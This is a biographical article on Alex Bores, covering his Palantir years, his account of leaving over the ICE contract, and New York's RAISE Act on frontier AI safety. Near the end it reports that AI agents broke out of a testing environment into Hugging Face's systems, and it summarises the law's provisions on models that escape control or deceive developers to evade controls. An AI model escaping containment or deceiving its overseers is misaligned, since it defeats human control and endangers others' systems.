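# Alex Bores before the New York Assembly: computer science, Palantir and the ICE contract

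## Education and work at Palantir, to 2019

Alex Bores is a Democrat from Manhattan who has represented the 73rd district in the New York State Assembly since January 2023. He co-wrote the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and in June 2026 he lost a primary for a seat in Congress. From November 2014 to March 2019 he worked at Palantir, a US company whose software helps governments and firms combine and search data they already hold. Bores points to those years as proof that he knows how to make government work, while his critics treat them as a reason not to trust him. Most of the published detail comes from Bores himself and is worth checking against other records where they exist.

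Peter Thiel, Alex Karp, Joe Lonsdale and others founded Palantir. The CIA helped it get started, and it became famous for software that targeted terrorists after the September 11 attacks, according to East Side Feed's *One-time Exec at Controversial Tech Giant Enters Dem Assembly Race*, a local news report from Bores's first campaign in 2022. Palantir's customers include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Arguments about Bores often involve two ICE divisions: Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates trafficking, smuggling and similar crimes, and Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), which arrests, detains and deports people. ICE was already working with Palantir when Bores arrived, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance*, and Bores says he never worked on that contract.

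### Labor relations first, computing later

Bores took his first degree at Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, graduating in 2013. The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill* traces that choice to 1998, when he joined his father on a picket line during a lockout of television workers. At Cornell he joined the debate team, and his fellow students elected him to the university's board of trustees. He told the paper that watching the chief executives and foundation presidents on the board at work was "better than any MBA".

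He also helped run a student campaign against Nike, which had refused to give severance pay to 1,800 workers in Honduras. The students pressed their universities to end their contracts with the company. Cornell and other universities did so, and in 2010 Nike paid the workers $1.5 million, or about $830 each. Bores has recalled a fellow student responding to the campaign by saying that the jobs would be automated anyway. This is a weak argument against severance, since a company can owe its workers money whatever later happens to their jobs. But it meant that Bores encountered automation as a labor issue years before he wrote any law about AI.

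After Cornell, Bores did economic modeling for litigation at Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, in 2013 and 2014. Such consultants use records from both sides of a lawsuit to estimate, for example, how much money investors lost because a company misled them. He soon moved to fairly similar work at Palantir, organizing evidence for government lawyers.

Bores earned his computer science degree, a master's from Georgia Tech, while he was already working. He specialized in machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program works out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. His official biography, the New York State Assembly's *Alex Bores*, lists the degree without a year. His claim to be the first New York Democrat elected with a computer science degree rests on this master's. It is also his most direct training in the methods behind today's AI, more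 direct than the Palantir work he usually describes.

### What Palantir's software does

Large agencies usually have plenty of data, but in incompatible forms. One database may identify people by Social Security number, another by name and date of birth, and a third may consist of scanned letters. Data integration means converting these records to a consistent form so that people can search and analyze them together. Palantir does this with what it calls an ontology, a model of the real things the data describe (a person, a loan, a pharmacy) and how they are linked. The news site ForkLog describes the result as a single model of relationships built from disparate databases.

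The Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Palantir Relational Information Management Application (PRIMA)* (2018) is a good public description of Palantir software from Bores's years at the company. The department's Civil Division used PRIMA for investigations and lawsuits. The data came from hard drives that an opposing party had handed over, case folders in the division's document-review software, or files that lawyers uploaded. PRIMA identified what each source contained, extracted it, and transformed it into the system's "object model". It also recorded where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and how it had changed since.

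Lawyers could then search by keyword, by limits such as a date range or a sum of money, by an area on a map, or by links. In the department's example of a link search, a lawyer could start from a set of messages, find everyone who took part in them, and then find the other messages between those people. Permissions could be as narrow as a single cell of a table. When a user shared an item, the colleague got a link rather than a copy and saw only the parts they had permission to see.

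All of this uses only facts already in somebody's files, but it can show that two files are about the same thing, which may be what matters in a fraud case.

### From data scientist to government lead

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014, the month he turned 24. In the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), an interview with a panel of local journalists, Nicole Gelinas asked him what his goal had been. He said he had no grand goal. Barack Obama was president, Bores believed government could be a force for good, and he thought people who believe this have "the burden of proving it". Palantir's leader, Alex Karp, was saying forcefully that the company existed to help government work. Bores was recalling this more than eleven years later, in the middle of a campaign, but his account is modest and fits the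 period. City & State notes that Karp was then known as a critic of Donald Trump.

Bores rose through the posts of project lead and enterprise lead. For his last two years, East Side Feed reported, his title was "U.S. government lead", with a focus on strategic partnerships. City & State describes him as one of a few people leading Palantir's federal work, so he did not head all of its government business. The agencies he names as customers are mostly civilian. His later jobs also seem to have involved a lot of work with people outside the company. By his own account, he worked with other firms on better prices for government agencies and brought in another contractor for a public health project.

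Bores worked at Palantir for four years and four months. Press accounts tend to round this up to "nearly five years" (City & State) or five (Saltonstall, 2026, *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS*).

### Following one loan

Bores's most instructive example concerns the Justice Department's cases against banks over the 2008 financial crisis. The cases were about residential mortgage-backed securities. When it announced its settlement with Morgan Stanley, the department explained that such a security consists of a pool of home loans, and that its price and expected performance depend partly on who the borrowers are and what the houses are worth. An investor who buys a share of the pool cannot inspect thousands of loans, so they rely on what the bank says about them.

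Banks checked at least some of the loans before pooling them. A Department of Justice statement of facts on the Royal Bank of Scotland describes the usual routine. A credit officer picked a sample of the loans, the original lender gave access to its files, and outside reviewers checked each file for serious problems. So the banks often had a written record of which loans were bad, and the legal question was what they did with that knowledge.

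According to Bores, Palantir helped by treating each loan as an object that investigators could track, which let them see banks moving a flawed loan from one security to another.

In an invented example, a reviewer's spreadsheet marks loan 1047 as a failure because the borrower's stated income is not believable. The loan is on the March draft list for security A but not on the final list in April. In June the bank sells security B, which includes loan 1047, perhaps under a new reference number. A lawyer who reads only the papers on security A would think the bank had caught a bad loan and removed it, and nothing in the papers on security B distinguishes the loan from several thousand others. The ontology has a single object for loan 1047, linked to the failed review and all three lists. The lawyer can therefore search for every loan that failed a review and later went into a security, and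 find 1047 with the dates in order.

Matching records of the same loan is the difficult step. If the reference number changed, the software or an analyst has to recognize the loan by its address, amount and date, and a wrong match would mean accusing a bank of something it did not do. The history attached to each piece of data matters partly for this reason, because it lets a lawyer check the original spreadsheet.

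The closest published parallel involves a lender rather than an investment bank. According to The WBK Firm's *DOJ Announces $1.5 Billion Settlement with Multinational Corporation over Allegedly Faulty RMBS*, the Justice Department alleged that when an investment bank rejected a defective loan, the lender would look for another buyer without mentioning the rejection. The parent company's auditors examined fifty rejected loans and found that 30 percent had significant underwriting problems and had gone to another bank anyway. Bores describes loans moving between securities rather than between buyers, but an investigator would catch both in the same way.

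### The $20 billion

Bores told the New York Editorial Board that he worked with the Justice Department to pursue large banks over the financial crisis and "recover $20 billion for taxpayers". He did not say which banks. The department's 2023 announcement of the last settlement in these cases, *UBS Agrees to Pay $1.435 Billion for Fraud*, gives a total of more than $36 billion in civil penalties from 19 banks, lenders and rating agencies.

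Four settlements from 2016 and early 2017, in the middle of Bores's time at Palantir, happen to add up to almost exactly his figure. The Department of Justice announced settlements of $7.2 billion with Deutsche Bank and $5.28 billion with Credit Suisse. Morgan Stanley paid $2.6 billion, and Goldman Sachs agreed to pay more than $5 billion (Department of Justice, *Goldman Sachs Agrees to Pay More than $5 Billion*). Much of the total was not money for the Treasury. Inside Mortgage Finance (2017) separated the cash that Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse owed the department from the relief they promised to consumers. Goldman's total also included $1.8 billion in other relief, some of it for homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth.

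| Bank | Settlement ($ billion) | Civil penalty ($ billion) | Relief and other payments ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | 7.2 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Credit Suisse | 5.28 | 2.48 | 2.8 |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.06 | 2.385 | 2.675 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2.6 | 2.6 | none |
| Total | 20.14 | 10.565 | 9.575 |

The match may be a coincidence, and other groupings of the 19 settlements could produce a similar sum. If these are the cases Bores means, $20 billion is a fair headline total, but "for taxpayers" overstates the benefit because only about half was penalties. If he means penalties alone, he is claiming a part in more than half of everything the department collected over these securities.

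No one can say what percentage of the credit belongs to Palantir or to Bores. The Justice Department credits 11 U.S. Attorneys' Offices, its Civil Division and a working group of more than 200 attorneys, investigators, analysts and other staff from dozens of agencies. That group started in 2012, two years before Bores joined Palantir. The department's announcement of the UBS settlement does not mention Palantir, but this proves little, because prosecutors' press releases do not usually credit software suppliers.

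Other records make a contribution plausible, since the Civil Division had Palantir software and worked on these cases. But the Department of Justice names no mortgage case in its 2018 description of PRIMA, and it dates the system's most recent security accreditation to July 2017, after all four settlements, though an earlier version may have been running. It also says that lawyers used PRIMA's analysis to understand their material, not as evidence. The software could point a lawyer to a particular loan, but the lawyer still had to prove the case from the bank's own documents. Bores's claim to have worked on the bank cases is credible. The $20 billion is what the government obtained in cases he says he worked on, and it doesn't measure what he or Palantir achieved.

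### Pharmacies, epidemics and veterans' hospitals

The same approach suits other kinds of fraud. Bores says he helped the Justice Department shut down "pill mills", businesses that hand out opioids with little medical reason, and he told The Cornell Daily Sun that he also worked on Medicare fraud. Here the objects to track are pharmacies, doctors and patients. If one pharmacy dispenses many times more opioids than similar pharmacies nearby, and most of its prescriptions come from the same two doctors, an investigator can start with them. The Department of Justice describes this sort of use for PRIMA, analyzing health care records to find outliers and patterns of behavior. An outlier is only a lead, since a pharmacy next to a cancer hospital will also dispense a lot of opioids.

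Bores worked with another contractor on monitoring epidemics for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. His description of his work for the Department of Veterans Affairs has varied. In 2022 he told East Side Feed that the work was meant to get better supplies to hospitals. In 2026 he told the New York Editorial Board that it helped the department "better staff their hospitals". Both descriptions may be true of one large project, but neither includes a result that an outsider could check.

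Bores has also said that he built software to defend the government against cyberattacks after China obtained the records of millions of security clearances, including his own. According to his New York State Assembly biography, his engineering work helped the Justice Department and two Manhattan district attorneys solve violent crimes, though the biography does not name his employer at the time. His campaign says that he declined a government request to expand a Justice Department contract to cover immigration.

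In 2022, East Side Feed asked Bores about possible overreach. He answered that, as far as he knew, none of the work combined data "across different customers", and that his teams used data each agency already had access to. This assurance is narrower than it may sound, because one customer's system can hold records from many sources. For PRIMA, the Department of Justice listed other federal agencies, state and local governments, foreign governments, private companies and commercial data brokers as sources, and the data could include Social Security numbers, patient numbers and alien registration numbers. The protection for the people in the files came from permissions, audit logs and legal limits on what each agency could collect.

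### A company that distrusted AI

Palantir now sells AI, and Saltonstall calls it "a software and AI company". But Bores has said that when he worked there, Palantir was "aggressively anti-A.I." and saw data integration as the real source of value.

This view was reasonable. A program that learns from examples will learn the wrong thing if the same loan appears three times under three numbers, and an agency that has sorted out its records may find that a plain search answers its question. The view also suited Palantir commercially, because its main product was data integration.

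The Department of Justice's paperwork fits what Bores remembers. In 2018 the department described PRIMA in terms of integration, search, link analysis and statistics, and did not mention machine learning. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the USA Palantir Data Analytic Platform (USAPDAP)* (2025), on a similar system for the U.S. Attorneys' offices, repeats whole sentences from the 2018 description but also describes a new component, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which writes summaries of cases. The department expects those summaries to inform investigative decisions and litigation strategy. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 form prompts officials to mention AI and machine learning, and the 2018 form did not. Officials might have left out a minor learning component in 2018, but they are unlikely to have left out one that was central to the product.

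Bores's years at Palantir gave him little direct experience of the kind of AI that the RAISE Act covers. He left more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Training a large language model on text sets billions of numerical values, and its developers find out what it can do largely by testing it afterward. Linking mortgage files doesn't teach someone how to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, or how far to trust a developer's own tests. His machine learning degree is better preparation for that work, and his experience as a legislator may be even more useful.

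Knowledge of how governments use powerful software does carry over, including who may see which records, whether anyone reads the audit logs, and how a tool that an agency bought for one purpose ends up serving another. AI makes some of these problems harder. When a PRIMA search turned up loan 1047, a lawyer could open the spreadsheet behind it, but if a language model's summary of a case leaves out the one document that matters, the lawyer can discover the omission only by reading the file.

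## Leaving Palantir over the ICE contract, 2017 to 2019

Bores says he quit Palantir because of its work for ICE. When he first ran for office in 2022, East Side Feed reported that he left when the company's leaders decided to renew a contract with the agency. He was not at Palantir when ICE signed the best-known contract in September 2014, two months before he joined, or when ICE renewed it in the summer of 2019, several months after he left. In his fuller account, executives made clear ahead of the renewal that they would not write limits on deportation work into the contract, and he then made plans to leave.

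### ICE's two Palantir systems

HSI first tried Gotham, the Palantir product behind both of its systems, in the fall of 2010, according to ICE records (ICE, 2019). The privacy group EPIC obtained the records after suing in 2017 for details of the Palantir systems. The first contract began on September 14, 2011, and produced FALCON, which HSI's agents and analysts use to search and map data held in many places. A later opinion piece in CounterPunch put FALCON awards since 2016 at more than $60 million.

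Most of the argument about Bores concerns the other system, Investigative Case Management (ICM). ICE (2014) announced the award of the $41,629,069.08 ICM contract, HSCETC14C0002, on September 26, 2014. Like the loan-tracking software, ICM links records, in this case of people, businesses, vehicles, vessels, aircraft and "things" that agents attach to case files. The fullest public description is the *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016), from ICE's parent department, DHS. By default, every user could see every other user's records, so that agents in different cities would notice if they were pursuing the same person.

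Both HSI and ERO had access to ICM. The 2014 procurement papers did not mention ERO, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Provides the Engine for Donald Trump's Deportation Machine* (2017). But in June 2016, with Barack Obama still president, DHS described two ways ERO used ICM. Its officers managed cases there when they wanted a criminal prosecution for an immigration offense. They also looked up information there for civil cases, which include ordinary deportations, but managed those cases in a separate system.

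### From the first protests to the renewal

Donald Trump took office in January 2017 after promising mass deportations. Early in his term, Palantir said it would work with HSI and not with ERO, according to City & State. On March 2, The Intercept reported that ERO also had access to ICM. Palantir declined to comment. Nine days later, dozens of people demonstrated outside Peter Thiel's home in San Francisco. The Intercept's *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* (2017) opens with that protest. ICM became fully operational that August.

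Protest inside the company took longer to become public. *The war inside Palantir* (2019), a Washington Post article by Dwoskin and MacMillan, reported, citing three unnamed people, that more than 200 employees had signed a letter to Alex Karp about the ICE work in 2018. A day earlier, Washington Technology's *ICE extends Palantir's case management contract* (2019) had observed that Palantir did not seem to have faced unrest from its staff. So it isn't very surprising that one employee's objections left no public trace at the time.

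Bores left in March 2019. On May 15 ICE asked whether any other company could run ICM, although it already assumed that switching was not feasible. Four companies replied. ICE rejected all four in its *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019), saying that ICM is built on Gotham and that only Palantir can change Gotham's code.

ICE approved the renewal on July 22, 2019, and posted the papers on August 19. The renewal is usually dated to August, when the public found out about it. ICE had blacked out the price of $49,874,018.14, but anyone could read it by selecting the hidden text, according to The Mercury News' *ICE Renews Controversial Palantir Software Contract* (2019). The article also reported a July protest of several hundred people and a smaller one in August at Palantir's headquarters. The new order began on September 25. HigherGov's federal contract record, *GS35F0086U-70CTD019FR0000268*,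 lists one bid and a final total of $43.6 million.

Palantir continued to insist that its customer was HSI. Ryan Beiermeister, a lead product manager, told Pressman so on the record in December 2019, for *Controversial Startup Palantir Denies Assisting ICE With Family Separations* (2019). HSI did hold the contract, but the statement left out who else could use the software. Palantir had also claimed that ICE used its technology only in criminal investigations, which is hard to reconcile with what DHS wrote in 2016 about civil cases.

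Palantir has since given up the distinction. ERO now uses Palantir's ImmigrationOS, which is built on ICM, according to ExecutiveGov. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some employees were still worried about the project months after it began. In November 2026 Karp said the immigration crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026).

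### Three case types at the Justice Department

In April 2026, Bores gave his most detailed account of leaving Palantir in an interview on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, titled *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* He began with the Justice Department, where he was leading Palantir's project when the administration changed.

Bores said the contract there covered three types of case, and both sides had to agree on each. In early 2017 he met the department's new leadership and asked what they wanted to work on. They proposed the opioid epidemic, and he agreed. He also agreed to their second proposal, violent crime, "as long as it's not a dog whistle". Bores says he rejected their third, civil immigration, telling them, "We're not touching that."

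If the clause worked as Bores describes, it gave him a lot of power for someone who was not a top executive. A type of case stayed out of the project unless Palantir agreed to it, and as project lead he could decline. He could do this without a contractual ban on immigration work and without accusing the department of planning anything improper. He says the project did no civil immigration work while he was on it, and that other Palantir projects made different decisions.

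The evidence for this story is Bores's own account and that of his campaign, which also says he refused such a request. The contract would show whether the clause existed, and anyone who was at the meeting could confirm what he said. The story is specific enough that former officials could contradict it, which counts slightly in its favor. But it concerns the Justice Department, and refusing immigration work there in 2017 is not the same as objecting to the ICE contract.

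### The guardrails he wanted at ICE

Bores said that he and other employees wanted similar protection in the ICE contract. He told The Ezra Klein Show that under Obama, HSI used the software against human trafficking, drug trafficking and sometimes counterfeiting, which he called uncontroversial. After Trump took office, the government tried to give ERO access to the software for deportations. Employees who were not cleared for the project could not always see what was happening. They asked why Palantir didn't write a ban on deportation use into the contract, as it had written limits into others. Executives eventually made clear that they would renew the contract without a ban, and Bores said he then "made plans to quit."

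ERO had access to ICM earlier than Bores says. Seven months before Trump's inauguration, DHS had already described ERO officers looking up civil cases in it. HSI's work under Obama was also more disputed than he suggests. The Intercept pointed out that HSI had carried out some of that period's most controversial workplace raids. Bores says he was never cleared for the ICE project, so he may not have known about the earlier access.

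His claim that 2017 changed things still has some merit. In 2016 DHS gave priority to deporting people it considered a danger to national security or public safety, along with those who had entered illegally or otherwise undermined border control. Access to the same records has a different effect under a president who wants to deport millions.

A ban would have been technically possible. ICM gave each user permissions based on their role and logged everything they did. ICE could have removed ERO's accounts, or kept them only for criminal prosecutions, and Palantir could have asked for the logs as proof. The company also had bargaining power, because ICE considered it the only firm able to keep ICM running.

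But the Justice Department contract was different, because Bores was turning down work that had not started. At ICE, Palantir would have been asking the agency to give up access that its deportation officers had had for about three years. Closing ERO's accounts might also have achieved little, because HSI had helped ERO with a large enforcement operation in February 2017, and an HSI agent could still look someone up and pass on the result. An effective ban would have had to cover the purpose of a search as well as the person making it, and purposes are much harder to check in a log. The proposal was reasonable, but it would have been difficult to enforce even if Palantir had agreed to it.

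### What he said in 2022 and in 2026

Bores told the main parts of this story in 2022, before anyone ran ads about it, so he didn't make it up in 2026 to answer the super PAC. He told East Side Feed that he had never done any of the ICE work, had argued against it inside the company, and left once its leaders chose to renew the contract without "safeguards that I was recommending". He had some reason to describe his exit favorably even then, because he was already a candidate and Palantir was already awkward to have on a résumé.

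Bores's two versions differ in emphasis. In 2022, he said he had recommended the safeguards himself, and he seemed to have left as soon as the executives decided. In 2026, he described himself as one of a number of upset employees and said he left after a job search. The later version is less heroic and fits the dates better. He doesn't say in either version when the executives refused, which is the date that would help most in judging his account.

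It is also unclear which renewal Bores means, because he mentions only a contract with HSI, which could be ICM or FALCON. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, told City & State that he had expected the August 2019 renewal before it happened, which suggests ICM. But ICE was renewing FALCON as well. On November 9, 2018, four months before Bores left, ICE (2018) gave notice of a new FALCON contract with a base period and two optional one-year extensions. The Mercury News reported that, as of August 2019, the FALCON contract was due to expire in November and ICE could extend it a year at a time. ICE most likely signed that contract around the end of 2018, while Bores was still at Palantir. If employees were arguing about that one, his 2022 wording is closer to the literal truth than it looks.

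### Whether he worked for ICE

Bores says he never worked on the ICE contract. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system, but his campaign told City & State that Palantir used the software to read banks' loan tapes (files that list the loans in a pool) for the Justice Department and did not use it for ICE (*Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, 2026).

The patent is public, but the statement about where Palantir used the software comes from the campaign. It is plausible, since the bank cases required reading loan tapes. It is harder to prove that the work was completely separate from ICM, because ICM was a commercial product that Palantir had adapted for HSI, and a company can reuse an improvement made for one customer in another customer's system. But that possibility would apply to a great many Palantir engineers, and it is very different from building a deportation system.

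### Two years, a new job and the stock options

City & State examined Bores's account in January 2026 and found three weaknesses. He stayed for two years after the ICE work became a public controversy. He had another job lined up when he left. When the reporters asked how he had objected internally, he described only conversations with colleagues.

The two years from 2017 to 2019 are the most awkward, and the timing fits two explanations. Bores may have hoped to change the contract and stayed until the executives decided, because a customer and a supplier can rewrite terms most easily at a renewal. Or he may have disliked the ICE work but not much minded working alongside it.

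Bores's next job is weaker evidence. He went to Merlon.ai, a now-defunct company that sold anti-money-laundering software to banks and, according to Cass, had no government contracts. Moving to a firm without government customers is consistent with his story but hardly proves it. The move does rule out a claim still circulating in December 2026, when Legal AF wrote in *Palantir INSIDER Turns Against Big Tech* (2026) that he had left to seek public office and regulate the AI industry. He did not run for the Assembly until 2022.

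The record lacks important detail about Bores's objections. If he signed the 2018 letter to Karp, it would be dated evidence that he objected before he ran for office. An email to a manager from that time would be equally useful. Conversations are harder to verify, though they are probably how employees raise most objections.

Cass also said that Bores gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Her statement leaves open how much the options were worth and whether Palantir offered them to keep him or in exchange for a signature. Refusing to sign fits with how freely he has criticized the company since. Few former employees criticize it so freely, which WGBH's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) attributes to non-disparagement agreements. Those forbid people to speak badly of the company, while nondisclosure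 agreements cover confidential information.

### The complaint and the exit interview

In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) posed a more serious challenge. Ezra Klein put its main points to Bores in their interview. Human resources had reportedly warned Bores about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker shortly before he left (Klein thought five days before), and Bores had reportedly said in his exit interview that he was leaving because of burnout and too much travel.

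Bores denied that the complaint had anything to do with his departure or that Palantir had disciplined him. He said he had retold an odd story from a client's presentation and someone had objected. He said human resources spoke to him once and dropped the matter, with no letter or file. He also said he had started interviewing for jobs many months before he had an offer.

Even if Bloomberg reported the complaint accurately, it is a poor explanation for why he left. Five days is very little time to find a job and leave, and City & State reported that he had already arranged the Merlon job when he left. A dated offer letter or resignation notice would settle the question.

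The exit interview matters more because it concerns his reasons for leaving. Bores says he has never seen the notes. He asked Bloomberg's reporter for them, and by his account she told him that she didn't have them either and that Palantir executives had described them to her. If so, the claim about burnout depends on how executives described their own company's records while Bores was publicly criticizing the company. Bores also has a motive for his denial, since he has a campaign to protect. He says he raised ICE "before and during", apparently meaning the interview, but he did not flatly deny mentioning burnout or travel.

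He may well have said both. Departing employees often give the reason least likely to start an argument, and a person can be tired of travel and also dislike the company's work. If the notes are accurate, they would weaken the claim that ICE was his only reason for leaving, but they would not show that he had no objection to the ICE work.

As further evidence, Bores said that Palantir emailed and called him a year later, begging him to come back. If he still has the email, it would suggest that the company didn't regard him as a problem employee, but it wouldn't show why he left.

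### What colleagues have said

Bores told Klein that several current Palantir employees had confirmed hearing him speak up about ICE. Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* quotes five unnamed Palantir employees, two current and three former. They saw the election ads about his Palantir work as opportunistic, and some thought the ads misrepresented his record. According to Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*, Bores told Fast Company that he "quit seven years ago over the ICE contract".

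Current employees take some risk in defending a man their executives are angry with, which makes their support more credible. But they can think an ad unfair without remembering what Bores said about ICE in 2018, and readers cannot judge how closely an unnamed colleague worked with him. Other employees told Fast Company that Palantir's approach to ICE had changed since he left. This helps Bores answer the charge that he built today's deportation software, but it also means the contract he says he quit over was more limited than Palantir's current work for ICE.

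## From start-ups to the RAISE Act, 2019 to 2025

After leaving Palantir, Bores worked at two start-ups before he ran for office. Wikipedia lists him as head of commercial and acting general manager at Merlon.ai, the anti-money-laundering company. The Candidate, a website of political profiles, describes the work as using AI to fight financial crime. If so, Bores worked for a company with an AI product several years before he wrote a law about AI, although his titles suggest that he ran the business and didn't build the models. He finished his master's in 2020, according to Ballotpedia, so he did all of his Palantir work before he had the degree.

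From 2020 to 2022 he worked at Promise, which helped local governments and utilities offer financial relief and interest-free payment plans. He was head of customer success and data, and later president of its transportation and tax practice. In 2022 he told East Side Feed that his work with four states during the pandemic had helped 50,000 people keep their heat and water. According to a biography on the Family Online Safety Institute's site, he built Covid relief software that did the same for 50,000 families, which would be perhaps twice as many people. The 2022 claim is safer to repeat because Bores made it himself, soon after the work.

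### The 2022 campaign

Bores announced his run for the Assembly in the first week of March 2022, after the district's member, Dan Quart, said he would retire. By mid-March Bores had declared more than $83,000, the most of any candidate in the primary excluding personal loans, according to Our Town's *Alex Bores Plans to Tackle Politics Like He’s Tackled Tech* (2022). His platform included the belief that "one person in Albany should know how tech works", according to Wikipedia.

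In practice this mostly meant making government run better. Bores wanted money spent on subway signals so that more trains could run, and he liked to mention that he had got the Roosevelt Island tram onto Google Maps. He had also co-founded a nonprofit, Foresight Partners, which trained political campaigns in cybersecurity after the 2016 election. Citizens Union's *Voters Guide* (2022) gives that as his occupation and describes him as focused on using technology effectively in state government.

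His main proposal for regulating technology was a privacy law like those in California and Virginia. Companies would have to tell customers how they shared data, and customers could have their data deleted when they left a service. Bores told East Side Feed that New Yorkers needed protection "from companies that do combine data and build large datasets". Of his 2022 campaign policies, this was the most clearly related to his old job, in which he had spent four years helping agencies combine data. Neither newspaper profile nor the voters guide mentions AI, and ChatGPT came out three weeks after he won the general election.

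Bores's New York State Assembly biography says he is the "only" Democrat in elected office anywhere in the state who has a computer science degree. He has also claimed to be the first, which is harder to prove. Confirming "only" would require knowing the degrees of every elected Democrat in New York, from the 213-member legislature down to village trustees and school boards, and confirming "first" would require the same information about everyone who held those offices before. Our Town repeated the claim in 2022 without explaining how anyone had checked it. The claim, which leaves out Republicans, is plausible for the legislature, but one other Democrat with a computer science degree on a town board would disprove it for the state as a whole.

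### How the bill became law

Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the Assembly on March 5, 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of the June text in a database of AI policy documents, lists him first, followed by 40 co-sponsors. Andrew Gounardes, a Democrat from Brooklyn, introduced the Senate version on March 27. Both houses passed the bill on June 12, according to the legislative tracker Open States, and it reached Governor Kathy Hochul on December 9.

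Hochul signed it ten days later, but only after winning large changes. A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders and a bill's sponsor, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. These can be technical, but in this case they replaced the entire article that the June bill had created. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they brought the act into line with California's AI safety law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

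The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, the state is registering developers but cannot yet enforce the safety rules.

### What the law requires

The New York State Senate's copy of the amended law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

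Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework." The plan must describe how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It must also cover models the company uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime carried out by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes human control.

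Suppose a company promises in its plan not to release any model that scores above a certain level on a test of bioweapons knowledge until it has added filters. If it releases such a model without the filters, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its plan, even if nobody has been hurt. But the company chooses the test and the level, and it can change them later as long as it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days.

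Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The attorney general can seek fines only from large frontier developers.

DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, receives the reports, writes rules and charges the large developers for its costs. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, Spangler reported in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according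 to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The legislature had passed a rather different bill, which is still available as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

| | June 2025 text | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with most of the duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
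| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Severe harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No general ban |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and state homeland security division | DIGIT |
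| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change in what counts as an incident may matter more than the lower fines, which drew attention. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

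In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026). The June text would probably have required the developer to report such an incident, but if a similar one happened in 2027 and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to tell New York.

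### The distillation clause

Knowledge distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computing, so a law based only on computing will not cover it. The RAISE Act's June text addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The first version, from March and also on the New York State Senate's site, set no minimum cost for the distilled model itself.

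The distillation clause would have added duties only for large developers. If a lab spent $150 million training a model and another $8 million distilling a smaller one from it, both would be frontier models under the June text, and the lab would have to follow the rules for each. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling the same model would also have made a frontier model. But because it had not spent $100 million training such models, it would not be a large developer and would have no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have stopped large labs from releasing cheap, capable models without safety checks, and would have done little about outsiders copying the labs' models.

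Of everything in the bill, the distillation clause looks most like the work of someone with a degree in machine learning. That is only an inference, and the news at the time could also explain the clause. In January 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used distillation to train on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Bores introduced his bill about five weeks later, and any legislator with a technically informed adviser could have asked for the same clause.

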